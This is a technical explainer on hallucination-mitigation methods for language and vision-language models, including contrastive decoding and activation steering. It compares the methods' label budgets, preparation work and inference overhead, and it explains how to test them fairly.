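# Comparing hallucination-mitigation methods fairly: calibration data, preparation cost and inference overhead

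## How mitigation methods work and where their costs fall

Large language models sometimes write things that are false, or that the text or image they are working from doesn't support. Researchers call both faults hallucination, and they have built many methods that reduce it without retraining the model. Some of these methods need preparation before deployment, when somebody collects labelled examples, runs the model on them and stores the result. This work is the preparation cost. Other methods need almost no preparation but add computation, time and memory to every answer, which is the inference overhead. Accuracy scores measure neither, so two methods with equal scores can differ widely in how much work they require and when they require it.

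### False, or only unsupported

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with a case in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and a user asks who holds it today. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while the newer name is correct but not supported by the passage. If the user instead asks who held the office according to the passage, the old name is the correct answer.

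Broad definitions of hallucination do not separate unfaithfulness to a source from factual error. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. This definition suits a survey of causes but not a comparison of methods, because a method can reduce one fault while increasing the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used NQ-Swap, a test that replaces the answer in each question's supporting document with a random name and counts that name as correct. Their decoding method raised the score of LLaMA-30B, an open model, from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. This is a large gain in faithfulness, but nearly all the answers that account for it are factually false.

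For vision-language models, which take an image along with text, hallucination usually means output that the image does not support, such as a caption that mentions a surfboard when the picture has none.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, and a stack of further layers updates these vectors. LLaMA-7B, a small model used in many of the experiments, has 32 such layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a stream in which each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vectors at each stage are the model's internal states, also known as activations or hidden states. After the last layer, the vocabulary head converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every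 token the model could write next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. One run through these steps is a forward pass. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities.

Attention heads in each layer carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head computes a key and a value for every position. It then compares the current position's query vector with the earlier keys to decide how much weight each corresponding value gets, and outputs the weighted mix.

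A language model generates text in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer from the last prompt position. It then uses each new token as input to produce the next, until the answer ends. The keys and values at earlier positions do not change as the answer grows, so the software keeps them in memory and computes only the new position at each layer. This technique, called key-value caching, avoids reprocessing the prompt for every new token.

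Caching affects both an intervention's overhead and how long an edit lasts. A method that also runs an altered version of the prompt has to keep a second cache, because the altered prompt produces different keys and values. Huang points out that changing the last prompt state differs from changing each new state or every position in the prompt, and that an edit persists only if it affects a key or value that later steps will read.

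### Five places to intervene

All the methods here leave the model's trained weights unchanged, or "frozen". Huang, who reviewed 116 works, sorts the methods into five kinds by what each one changes, and the office-holder question shows how different these kinds are.

A system can change the model's input. FreshPrompt, for instance, runs a web search and adds the results to the prompt. These may include a recent page that names a new office-holder. If that name is in neither the original prompt nor the model's memory, the model can only get it from a new source.

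If the right page is already in the prompt and the model still gives the old name from memory, new evidence won't help. A system can instead raise the scores of tokens that the page supports before the software picks one, or change the internal states that lead to those scores, usually by adding a vector partway through the forward pass.

Other systems correct the model's draft after it is finished. RARR looks for evidence on each claim and rewrites the unsupported ones. Chain-of-Verification has the model answer checking questions about its own draft, which may expose a mistake but relies on the same memory that produced it. The remaining option is to let the system decline to answer. It might sample several replies and decline when they disagree, but a widespread misconception will pass this check because the model repeats it consistently.

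The kinds can be combined freely. For example, a system that retrieves a page and then verifies its draft uses two of them. Huang separately grades how much preparation a method needs, from T0, for methods that use existing components directly, to T3, for methods that update the model itself.

Most of the measured comparisons cover methods that act on token scores or internal states. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) identifies three dominant families of inference-time methods for vision-language models: contrastive decoding, attention calibration and hidden-state modification. The first acts on token scores, and the other two act on internal states.

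### Changing token scores by contrast

Contrastive decoding compares two predictions for the same next token. One is the prediction the system prefers, p₊. The other is a reference, p₋, which the system has deliberately weakened or altered. For each candidate token w, Huang writes the score as

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

where a and b are weights. A token that only the preferred prediction favours rises against its competitors, and a token that does well in the reference too loses ground. Methods differ mainly in what they take away to make the reference.

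Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) obscures the picture's detail with random noise and runs the model on both the original and the noised image (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*). In the paper's example, a photograph of a black banana, the probability of "black" falls as the noise grows, and the model shifts towards "yellow" and "green", the colours that text associates with bananas. The noised prediction is therefore a rough measure of what the model would write from learned associations rather than from the image. VCD's score is (1 + α) times the logits with the original image, minus α times the logits with the noised one. Because logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant across tokens, this is the general score with a = 1 + α and b = α.

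In an invented example, "yellow" has probability 0.5 and "black" 0.4 with the clear image, and 0.7 and 0.1 with the noised image. If α is 1, the value Leng and colleagues used, "yellow" scores 2 log 0.5 − log 0.7, or about −1.03, and "black" scores 2 log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 0.47, so "black" overtakes "yellow".

The same arithmetic can rank an absurd token first. If such a token has a probability of 0.001 with the clear image and 0.0000001 with the noised one, it scores about 2.30, higher than both colours. Contrastive decoders therefore often add a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose normal probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Leng and colleagues set the fraction at 0.1. In this example the cut-off would be 0.05, which would remove the absurd token before the contrast is applied.

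Context-aware decoding (CAD) computes next-token scores with and without the source document. It multiplies the first set by 1 + α and subtracts α times the second, the same weights VCD uses, so tokens that the document makes much more likely gain the most. Shi and colleagues tested LLaMA with a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many the country had won. Without CAD, the model answered "Two", which fits its older training data.

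Layer contrast compares a model's layers without changing the input. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) applies the vocabulary head to an early layer as well as the final one and subtracts the early log-probabilities from the final ones, so a = b = 1. In the paper's example, the correct answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" keeps a similar probability at every depth, while "Olympia" gains probability in the upper layers, so the subtraction raises the score of "Olympia" relative to "Seattle". At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. Chuang and colleagues chose the candidate early layers using validation data, so even this method needs some preparation.

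| Method | Preferred prediction | Reference prediction | Weights a, b | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Original image | Noised image | 1 + α, α | A further forward pass |
| CAD | Question with passage | Question alone | 1 + α, α | A further forward pass |
| DoLa | Final layer | Earlier layer | 1, 1 | An extra readout in the same pass |

Later methods mostly keep the formula and vary the reference. *HTDC* (2026) lists decoders that disturb the instruction, perturb the hidden states, or drop the image and use the underlying language model alone. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of contrastive decoders for images, writes VCD and three other methods using the same formula with the same two weights.

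The effect of the subtraction is less certain than the formula suggests. Huang notes that a weakened prediction may have lost ordinary language competence along with its bias. A token that gains probability through the layers may be a fact, or it may be a mistake that the model is becoming more confident in.

### Changing internal states by steering

Activation steering moves a model's internal state in a chosen direction during generation. The basic rule is

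h′ = h + αv

where h is the state at some layer and position, v is a stored vector and α is the strength. (This α is unrelated to the one in VCD and CAD.) *Activation engineering* is another name for the approach, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives an early account of it.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) build the vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the model's state at that letter, subtract one state from the other, and average the differences over all the pairs. Using hundreds of varied pairs gives a less noisy vector than the single pair used in earlier work. They then test the vector at every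 layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it had the most effect at layer 13 and its neighbours. At run time, they add the vector at every position after the prompt.

One of their seven behaviours was hallucination, for which GPT-4 wrote the questions. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the hallucinating option an average probability of 0.54. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.42, and adding it raised it to 0.78. The vector therefore affects the model's choice, though in this test it increased hallucination more than it reduced it. An operator can't simply increase α to get a larger reduction, because larger multipliers made the model's open-ended text worse.

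Li and colleagues target their intervention more narrowly, at individual attention heads. They label question-and-answer pairs as true or false and train a probe, a small classifier, on each head's output. They select the heads whose probes best separate true from false, and shift each one's output in the direction from its average for false pairs to its average for true pairs. Because the shift is the same for every token, an operator can write it into the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer can add anyway.

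### What the common benchmarks test

Six benchmarks recur in comparisons of these methods.

- TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, with 817 questions in 38 categories by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021).
- FACTOR, from Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, tests whether a model finds a true next sentence more likely than three similar false ones.
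- POPE, from Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image.
- CHAIR measures the share of objects in a caption that are not in the image, and the share of captions with at least one such object.
- AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), tests free descriptions as well as yes-or-no answers about objects, attributes and relations, and needs no language model as judge.
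- MMStar, from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), tests general ability with 1,500 questions that a model cannot answer without the image.

TruthfulQA and FACTOR test truthfulness, while POPE, CHAIR and AMBER test whether the image supports the model's output. MMStar is used to check whether a method has damaged the model, not to measure hallucination. It uses hand-selected questions because older tests leaked. For example, the text model GeminiPro scored 42.9 percent on MMMU, a popular image benchmark, without seeing any images.

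The form of a test also affects a model's score. The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is yes, so a model that nearly always says yes gets about half the questions right. CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the request. When Li, Du and colleagues asked a model called mPLUG-Owl for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew to nearly three times the length, and the share with an invented object rose from 25.4 to 76.8 percent. A model can also avoid inventing objects by mentioning very little, so AMBER also measures how many of the objects in the image a description covers.

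### One question, two systems

Two systems built on the same frozen model receive the earlier World Cup question, with the same document in the prompt.

The first system's team chose steering. Weeks before launch, it gathered labelled pairs, ran the model on them, averaged the differences, tested layers and strengths on further labelled questions, and saved a vector. When the user asks about Argentina, the model processes the prompt once, then makes one forward pass for each new token, with one small addition in each pass. If the team has written the shift into the bias terms, as Li and colleagues did with Inference-Time Intervention, the addition is part of the model's ordinary computation.

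The team behind the second system chose CAD. It set α, perhaps after a few trials, and launched the same day without labelled pairs or a stored vector. When the user asks about Argentina, the model processes the prompt once with the document and once without it, keeping a cache for each. It then makes two forward passes for each token of the reply, and the software combines the two sets of scores to choose the token.

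When another user asks a different question, the steering team can reuse its vector without further preparation, provided the vector still suits that question. The CAD system has to run both passes again for every token of each new answer.

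## Listing what a method needs before it can be used

The team that chose steering for the World Cup question did most of its work before any user typed a question. A preparation inventory is a written list of that work for one method. It covers the labelled examples, anything the team trains, the settings it searches over, the files it has to keep, and the steps it must repeat for a new model or subject. The entries are kept separate because they require different resources. A team with plenty of computing time may have nobody who can label medical answers, and a team that reaches its model only through a text interface can't record internal states. Huang likewise treats access to weights, labelled examples, an outside search service and repeated forward passes as separate resources.

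### Four classes of preparation

The preparation scale in Huang's November 2026 review has four classes.

| Class | Work before deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None beyond connecting existing components | CAD, FreshPrompt |
| T1 | Estimating statistics, a threshold or a set of directions from examples, without fitting a predictor | DoLa |
| T2 | Fitting an auxiliary model, such as a probe, a controller or a retriever | Inference-Time Intervention |
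| T3 | Updating the model itself | Fine-tuning |

Of the review's 44 core studies, 32 are T0 and 12 are T1. All seven studies that change the input are T0, as are 11 of the 15 that act on token scores and 10 of the 16 that act on internal states. These counts can't show how common trained methods are in the field, because Huang limited the core to T0 and T1 and included T2 methods only for comparison.

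A running system often doesn't show which class its method belongs to. A team can subtract the internal states of two examples, average the differences over many labelled pairs, or train probes to decide which attention heads to change, and in all three cases the deployed system may only add a vector. The name of a method's family doesn't reliably identify the class either. Most contrastive decoders need no training, but Huang lists one that fits extra parameters to produce its reference prediction and another that uses reinforcement learning to decide when to switch on layer contrast. An inventory therefore has to name the exact variant.

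### Labels inside "training-free" methods

A "training-free" method leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can still need labels if someone chooses a setting by checking which value gives the most correct answers. Huang counts this as a calibration requirement even if the deployed method has no learned parameters, and so puts DoLa in T1.

DoLa chooses an early layer for every token from a range the operator sets beforehand. Chuang and colleagues split the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B into two ranges and the 80 layers of LLaMA-65B into four, then tried each range on validation questions and kept the best. The search takes only two to four runs, but every run needs questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA they used two-fold validation, choosing the range on one half of the questions and testing it on the other, so each choice rested on about 400 labelled questions.

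DoLa-static, a simpler version of DoLa, uses the same early layer for every token. Finding that layer means trying every candidate layer on validation questions, which takes more runs than DoLa needs. The best layer also varies with the kind of text, so the validation questions have to resemble the ones users will ask.

Choosing a range instead of a single layer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) repeated the range search for a variant of DoLa that picks layers by their attention patterns. For LLaMA-7B, the best range was layers 16 to 31 on TruthfulQA but layers 2 to 15 on FACTOR. The best range differed between the two benchmarks for five of the six main models.

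A team that moves such a method to a new kind of text should expect to search for a range again, or to borrow one that may not suit the new text. Chuang and colleagues had no validation set for the open-ended questions in Vicuna QA, so they used the range they had chosen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also took DoLa's plausibility cut-off of 0.1 and its repetition penalty of 1.2 from earlier studies. A borrowed value doesn't increase the number of labels a team needs, but the inventory should record its source because it may have been tuned for a different task.

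Confidence scores can come to need labelled data in a similar way. A system that declines to answer some questions needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model. The confidence it states is often badly off. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, corrected it with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to fit a non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the correction cut the average squared gap between Qwen3-8B's stated confidence and its accuracy from 0.467 to 0.027. A trained probe scored 0.031 on the same questions.

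Both methods used labels, so the narrow win does not show that a label-free method can beat a trained one. Yang and colleagues note that the correction makes the winning method training-based. They compare only the work done for each query, since they regard preparation as typically a one-time step.

A method designed to find truth without labels may still need them before it can be used for steering. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction in a model's internal states that scores opposite answers consistently. That direction is as likely to point towards falsehood as towards truth, so Li and colleagues needed labels to tell which way it pointed before steering with it. They had already used labels to pick one true and one false answer for each question.

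### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is a good case to practise on because Li and colleagues describe nearly every step of the preparation, although the method dates from 2023 and the models it was built for are long out of date. The steps for LLaMA-7B are as follows.

1. **Collect labels.** The 817 TruthfulQA questions come with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers each. Joining every question to each of its answers gives 5,918 pairs, each labelled true or false.
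2. **Record internal states.** The model reads each pair, and the software saves the output of every attention head at the last token. With 32 layers of 32 heads, that makes 1,024 vectors per pair, each with 128 numbers.
3. **Train the probes.** The team trains one linear probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs.
4. **Rank the heads.** The remaining fifth of the pairs shows how accurate each probe is. Many do no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, is right 83.3 percent of the time.
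5. **Compute the shifts.** For each head near the top of the ranking, the team computes the false-to-true direction and measures the standard deviation of the states along it.
6. **Choose how many heads to shift, and how far.** Li and colleagues tried a range of values for both and settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15, which moves each head's output by 15 standard deviations.

The full data set has 5,918 labelled pairs, but for the search in step 6, Li and colleagues used only a tenth of the questions. These 81 questions, half for training and half for validation, have about seven answers each, which gives roughly 590 labelled pairs. Li and colleagues also write that ITI can find its heads and directions with as few as 40 samples, which fits the training half alone. A label budget includes the examples used to choose settings, so the right entry for this small version is 81 questions,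 or about 590 labelled answers. The entry needs its unit because a reader who confuses questions with answers could be wrong by a factor of about seven.

Step 6 also depends on something outside the data set. To compare strengths, somebody has to grade the answers that the model writes at each one. Li and colleagues left this to two fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 13 billion parameters each, one judging whether an answer was true and the other whether it was informative. A team with no such judge would have to grade the answers by hand for every combination it tried. (How ITI scores against other methods with the same number of labels is a separate question.)

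Very little of this work survives into the deployed system. The probes have done their job once the heads are ranked, and the team can delete them. What remains is one constant vector for each layer l:

b_l = α Σ_h Q_l^h σ_l^h θ_l^h

Here θ is the direction for head h, σ is the standard deviation along it, and α is the strength. Q is the model's own matrix for carrying that head's output back into the main stream of 4,096 numbers. Heads outside the top 48 contribute nothing. Storing a full vector for all 32 layers at 16 bits, or two bytes, per number takes

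32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB.

The model's weights take up more than 13 gigabytes at the same precision. A team could store even less by keeping only the 48 head-level shifts, which take up 12 KiB, and computing the rest from the model's matrices.

If the team writes b_l into the model's bias terms, it does not need a separate file, and the serving software has nothing extra to load or apply. However, the team has to maintain its own edited copy of the model and edit it again whenever it wants a different strength. Li and colleagues published a copy of Llama 2 7B edited this way.

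### The search behind one steering vector

Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2, does not need the probes that ITI does. Most of its preparation is the search for the right layer and strength, which takes a long time when done carefully, so omitting the probes may save less work than it appears to.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applies the method to hallucination and six other behaviours. For hallucination, 900 labelled pairs go into building a vector at every layer, and another 300 labelled questions serve to choose among the layers. On a model with 32 layers, the search runs like this:

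| Stage | Settings | New runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No steering | 1 |
| Scan of all layers | 32 layers, each at strengths −1 and +1 | 64 |
| Closer search | Nine layers around the best one, each at nine strengths from −2 to +2 | up to 54 |
| Total | | up to 119 |

The closer search needs at most 54 new runs rather than 81, because strength 0 is the baseline and the scan has already covered −1 and +1, leaving six new strengths for each of the nine layers. If the best layer is near the top or bottom of the model, the window contains fewer layers and the search needs fewer runs. At 300 questions per run, 119 runs require scoring 35,700 questions for one behaviour in one model.

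Once the layer is chosen, Raj also checks how much general ability the model loses in order to choose the strength, using 4,418 questions from three public benchmarks at each of the nine strengths. This adds 39,762 scored questions, more than the whole search for the layer. The benchmarks come with answers, so they need no new labelling, but their questions still count towards the label budget because they help to choose a setting. The budget is then 900 + 300 + 4,418, or 5,618 labelled items, for an 8 KiB vector. Confirming the choice afterwards requires another set of questions that were not used to make it.

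Raj rescales every vector in a layer to the average length of the vectors for all seven behaviours, so that a strength of 1 adds a vector of the same length for each. Reproducing the published strengths exactly therefore requires the other six vectors, which took another 2,797 labelled pairs to build. A team that cares only about hallucination can use its own vector's length as the unit, but the published strengths will then not apply.

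A published layer is a reasonable place to start looking in a similar model, though a team would still want a short scan around it. For hallucination, Raj's search ended at layer 13 in all three of the 32-layer models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), which matches Panickssery and colleagues' result for Llama 2. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the search ended at layer 18, about two-thirds of the way up, compared with two-fifths in the other models.

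### Methods that train more

Some methods require much more preparation to fit each edit to its context. HIRE (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models*) keeps the vision-language model frozen and trains two small additional networks. One, the editor, computes a separate correction for each token's internal state. The other, the router, uses the state after the first layer to determine whether that token needs a correction. HIRE would be T2 on Huang's scale.

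The editor learns from pairs of internal states that the model produces for the same text, once with the original image and once with a noised copy. VCD also pairs original and noised images, but at run time. The editor needs no hallucination labels, but the router depends on them indirectly. For each training image, the model writes several captions with different patterns of editing, and CHAIR ranks them by how many invented objects they contain, which it can do only because people have already annotated the objects in each image. A team with its own kind of images, such as X-rays or factory parts, would have to produce similar annotations or find another way to rank the captions.

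Suo and colleagues report that gains level off at about 2,500 training samples, but that figure is only for the editor. Their main experiments used 2,000 samples for the editor and 8,000 for the router, so a team that budgeted for 2,500 would fall well short. At ten candidates per image, the router's samples alone require generating about 80,000 captions. Training took eight hours on a machine with four consumer graphics cards. Together, the two networks have 50 million parameters, which take up about 100 megabytes at 16 bits. This is nearly 400 times the size of ITI's vectors, but still small compared with the model.

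Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning (CASAL), from Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), trains the effect of steering into the model to make it decline questions it can't answer. The model first answers each training question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and the rest are dropped. CASAL computes a steering vector from the average internal states of the two groups, then adds it to the state for each question to get a target state. It trains part of a single layer to produce these target states without the vector, and puts the new weights back into the model. Although it starts from steering, CASAL is a T3 method and leaves no vector to load or apply at run time.

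CASAL's training reportedly takes about a thirtieth of the computation per token that LoRA needs. LoRA is the usual lightweight form of fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. CASAL uses less computation because its training target is inside the model, so each training step involves only the layer that changes. Ordinary fine-tuning compares the model's final output with the desired text, so each step has to run through every layer. With 640 examples, CASAL also reportedly matched or beat versions of the model fine-tuned by standard methods on 12,800.

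Neither figure includes the labelling. This required generating ten answers to each of 640 questions and checking all 6,400 against known correct answers, plus more for the questions that dropped out. Yang, Qiu and colleagues leave this out because the fine-tuned versions rely on the same known/unknown labels. That is fair when comparing CASAL with fine-tuning, but the inventory has to include the labels when comparing it with a method such as CAD, which doesn't need them.

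### What a team has to repeat

Preparation is a one-time task only while the model and the questions stay the same. A team that replaces its model has to redo most of the work, because directions and probes are specific to one model's internal states. Li and colleagues looked for new directions even in Alpaca and Vicuna, which are fine-tuned versions of the same LLaMA-7B, and Raj builds new vectors for each of four models. Settings may need changing too. Suo and colleagues used the maximum image noise for one vision-language model but had to reduce it for another, whose image-processing component could not handle badly corrupted pictures.

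ITI's 5,918 labels can be reused with a new model because they record whether a TruthfulQA answer is true, which doesn't depend on the model. CASAL's labels record which questions a particular model can answer, so a team that switches to a newer model has to generate and check ten answers per question again.

The evidence is more encouraging for using a method on a subject it wasn't prepared on. Li and colleagues applied ITI's TruthfulQA directions and settings unchanged to three other question sets, and accuracy rose slightly on all three. When Suo and colleagues retrained HIRE on a different collection of photographs, 30.6 percent of captions in the original test contained an invented object, compared with 30.2 percent with the usual training images and 51.3 percent without HIRE. CASAL, trained on one set of trivia questions, also worked on another.

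DoLa's layer range is the exception because it changed between benchmarks. All of these tests moved between public datasets of everyday photographs, short questions or multiple-choice items. They give little guidance to a team whose users ask for long answers about the company's own documents. Such a team should plan for at least a new search over settings.

### A blank inventory

The form below covers one method on one model. It is better to write "none" than to leave a blank when the answer is zero, and to write "not reported" when a published description does not give the number. Readers can then tell a method that needs no labels from one whose label count was not reported. Staff time has its own row because a team can't work it out later unless it keeps a log.

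| Item | What to enter | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Exact variant, and class T0 to T3 | |
| Fault | False output, or output that the source does not support | |
| Access | Text only, token scores, internal states or weights | |
| Labels for building | Number of examples used for directions, probes or training, with the unit (questions, answers, pairs or images) | |
| Labels for settings | Number of further examples used to choose layers, strengths or thresholds, including any general benchmarks | |
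| Source of labels | People, an existing data set, another model, or the model's own checked answers | |
| Examples discarded | Number collected or generated but not used | |
| Judges | Any model or person grading outputs during preparation | |
| Auxiliary training | What the team trains, its size, the hardware and the hours | |
| Search | Settings tried, number of runs and items per run | |
| Borrowed settings | Each value, its source, and the model and task it was chosen for | |
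| Stored artifacts | Each file and its size, or the weights that the team has edited | |
| Staff time | Hours spent on labelling, searching and checking | |
| New model | Which of the rows above the team must redo | |
| New subject | Which of the rows above the team must redo, and the evidence that the rest will carry over | |

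## Comparing methods on the same number of labelled examples

A fair test gives every method the same labelled examples. If a method that uses 81 labelled questions outscores one that uses none, its technique may be better, or its advantage may come mostly from the labels. In the second case, the other method might have improved just as much with the same labels. The simplest way to use labelled examples is few-shot prompting, which puts them in the prompt as worked examples and needs no access to the model's internal states. A team can also use them with a method that normally needs no labels, for example to choose CAD's α.

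### ITI against a prompt with the same examples

Li and colleagues ran such a test for ITI in 2023, using LLaMA-7B. They gave ITI, fine-tuning and few-shot prompting 5 percent of TruthfulQA each, or about 41 questions, because the few-shot examples had to fit within the model's prompt limit. All the systems, including the unmodified model, also got TruthfulQA's standard prompt, which includes a few trivia questions unlike those in the benchmark and instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero.

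| Method | Main score (%) | True (%) | Informative (%, approximate) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 |

The informative column is the main score divided by the share of true answers. Nearly all of the prompt's six-point lead over ITI comes from this column, because the two methods produced true answers about equally often. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt raised the score by almost seven points, while ITI hardly changed it. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the main score by another 1.9 points.

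These are averages over three runs, and ITI's results vary between runs. In a separate experiment with more labels, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0495 for ITI's main score. This must be a fraction, equal to about five percentage points, because 0.0495 percentage points would be less than the 0.12 points that a single question out of 817 is worth. The prompt's lead over ITI is therefore probably real, but the 1.9-point gain from combining them could easily be chance.

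ITI probably relied on more labels than the stated 5 percent. The number of heads and the intervention strength came from the earlier search on 81 questions, or 10 percent of TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues describe no new search for the equal-label test, so ITI seems to have benefited from about 40 questions outside its stated share. The prompt's share is also uncertain, because an appendix gives it as 10 percent. But even at 10 percent, the prompt would have used no more questions than ITI did in total, so the discrepancy doesn't explain the prompt's lead.

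Methods given the same number of questions can also receive different numbers of labels. Forty-one TruthfulQA questions come with about 300 labelled answers, some true and some false. ITI learns from both kinds, while ordinary worked examples show only true answers.

ITI's best-known result, raising the main score of the fine-tuned model Alpaca from 32.5 to 65.1, comes from a different experiment. That experiment had about half of TruthfulQA available for setting up each test and did not compare ITI with a few-shot prompt. The equal-label table is therefore a better guide to what ITI adds once a team has labels.

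### Newer tests often omit the prompt

Both prompting and steering may work differently on models newer than LLaMA-7B. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, reran ITI on TruthfulQA with four newer models. ITI raised the main score from 46.2 to 53.2 on Llama-3-8B and from 53.2 to 57.0 on Qwen-2.5-14B, but lowered it from 48.6 to 47.5 on Gemma-2-2B and from 55.3 to 53.2 on Qwen2.5-32B. Their own method, which adjusts each layer's state towards a target, did much better, reaching 84.7 on Qwen2.5-32B. They compared it with several other steering methods but not with a few-shot prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain would have come from using the same labels in a prompt.

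Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compare steering with prompting in *Steer Like the LLM* and write that steering methods "still struggle to outperform prompting". In one test, they tried to give Llama-3.1-8B a set of personality traits and scored how strongly its answers showed them at equal coherence. Prompting scored 95.7 and a standard averaged steering vector scored 30.2. A new steering method, trained to reproduce the prompt's effect on the model's internal states, scored 96.4. The test includes hallucination only as a trait to induce, so it is weak evidence about making a model more truthful.

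Some recent work on factuality does include prompting in its comparisons. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) tests both written instructions and steering vectors on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. The vectors need labelled examples of questions the model got right and wrong, while the instructions need no labels. *TRACESTEER* (2026) includes few-shot prompting and two kinds of steering among its baselines. It studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

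### Borrowing a score from another paper

Many papers save effort by copying a competing method's published score, which can mislead readers even when both papers use the same model and benchmark. Chuang and colleagues list TruthfulQA scores of 43.5 for ITI and 40.8 for DoLa, both with LLaMA-7B, so ITI appears to lead by 2.7 points. The three ITI figures in their table exactly match those from the equal-label test, which suggests that they copied the row.

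The unmodified model scored 30.5 in the ITI paper and 26.9 in the DoLa paper. Over these baselines, ITI gained 13.0 points and DoLa gained 13.9, so DoLa improved more even though its final score was lower.

Even the gains aren't fully comparable, because the two papers appear to calculate the score differently. Li and colleagues describe it as a product of two rates, while the figures in the DoLa paper fit a direct count of answers that are both true and informative. For LLaMA-33B, for instance, 62.5 percent of answers were true and 69.0 percent were informative. The product is 43.1 percent, but the table lists 31.7. If the product is also used for LLaMA-7B, DoLa raises the score from 29.3 to 41.4, a gain of 12.1 points, which puts ITI ahead again. Under either calculation, the leading method is ahead by only about a point. That is far less than ITI's variation between runs, so these figures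 can't rank the two methods.

The multiple-choice comparison is safer because the baselines are nearly equal, at 25.7 and 25.6. DoLa scored 32.2, well above ITI's 25.9 and close to few-shot prompting's 32.5. But DoLa's layer range was chosen using half the benchmark, which is many more labelled examples than either of the other methods had.

The remedy is to rerun every competing method on the same model, with the same questions and scoring. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares DoLa, ITI and a third method, TruthX, against the same baseline. The paper's own method, USteer, moves the model's internal states towards higher confidence at each step. On Llama-3.2-1B, ITI scored highest on one of four reasoning benchmarks, DoLa on another and USteer on the remaining two. The number of labelled examples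 each method used still needs checking, because Liu and colleagues call USteer training-free but chose its strength separately for each benchmark, using validation questions with known answers.

### Keeping three sets of questions apart

Labelled questions can be divided into three sets by purpose. The construction set is for building the method, for example by computing a direction, training a probe or supplying the examples in a prompt. The selection set is for choosing between settings, and the test set is for computing the reported score. If a question is in two of these sets, the score may partly reflect how well the method fits that particular question, which is called leakage.

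Benchmarks are often too small to divide three ways, so researchers use two-fold cross-validation. For ITI, Li and colleagues split TruthfulQA into halves of about 408 questions. They trained the probes, ranked the heads and computed the directions on one half, and tested on the other. They then swapped the halves and combined the results, so every question was scored using directions computed without it.

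The strength and the number of heads are less well separated from the test data. They came from the search on 81 of the 817 questions used for the score, so up to a tenth of the test questions influenced these settings. The effect is probably small because there are only two settings to choose, but a team can avoid it by repeating the search inside each half.

Leakage can also occur when a dataset is split by answer instead of by question. ITI's best probe reached 83.3 percent accuracy on a random split of question-and-answer pairs. Since each question has about seven answers, nearly every question in the validation set also had answers in the training set, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the topic and wording. All the answers to a question and its reworded versions should go into the same set.

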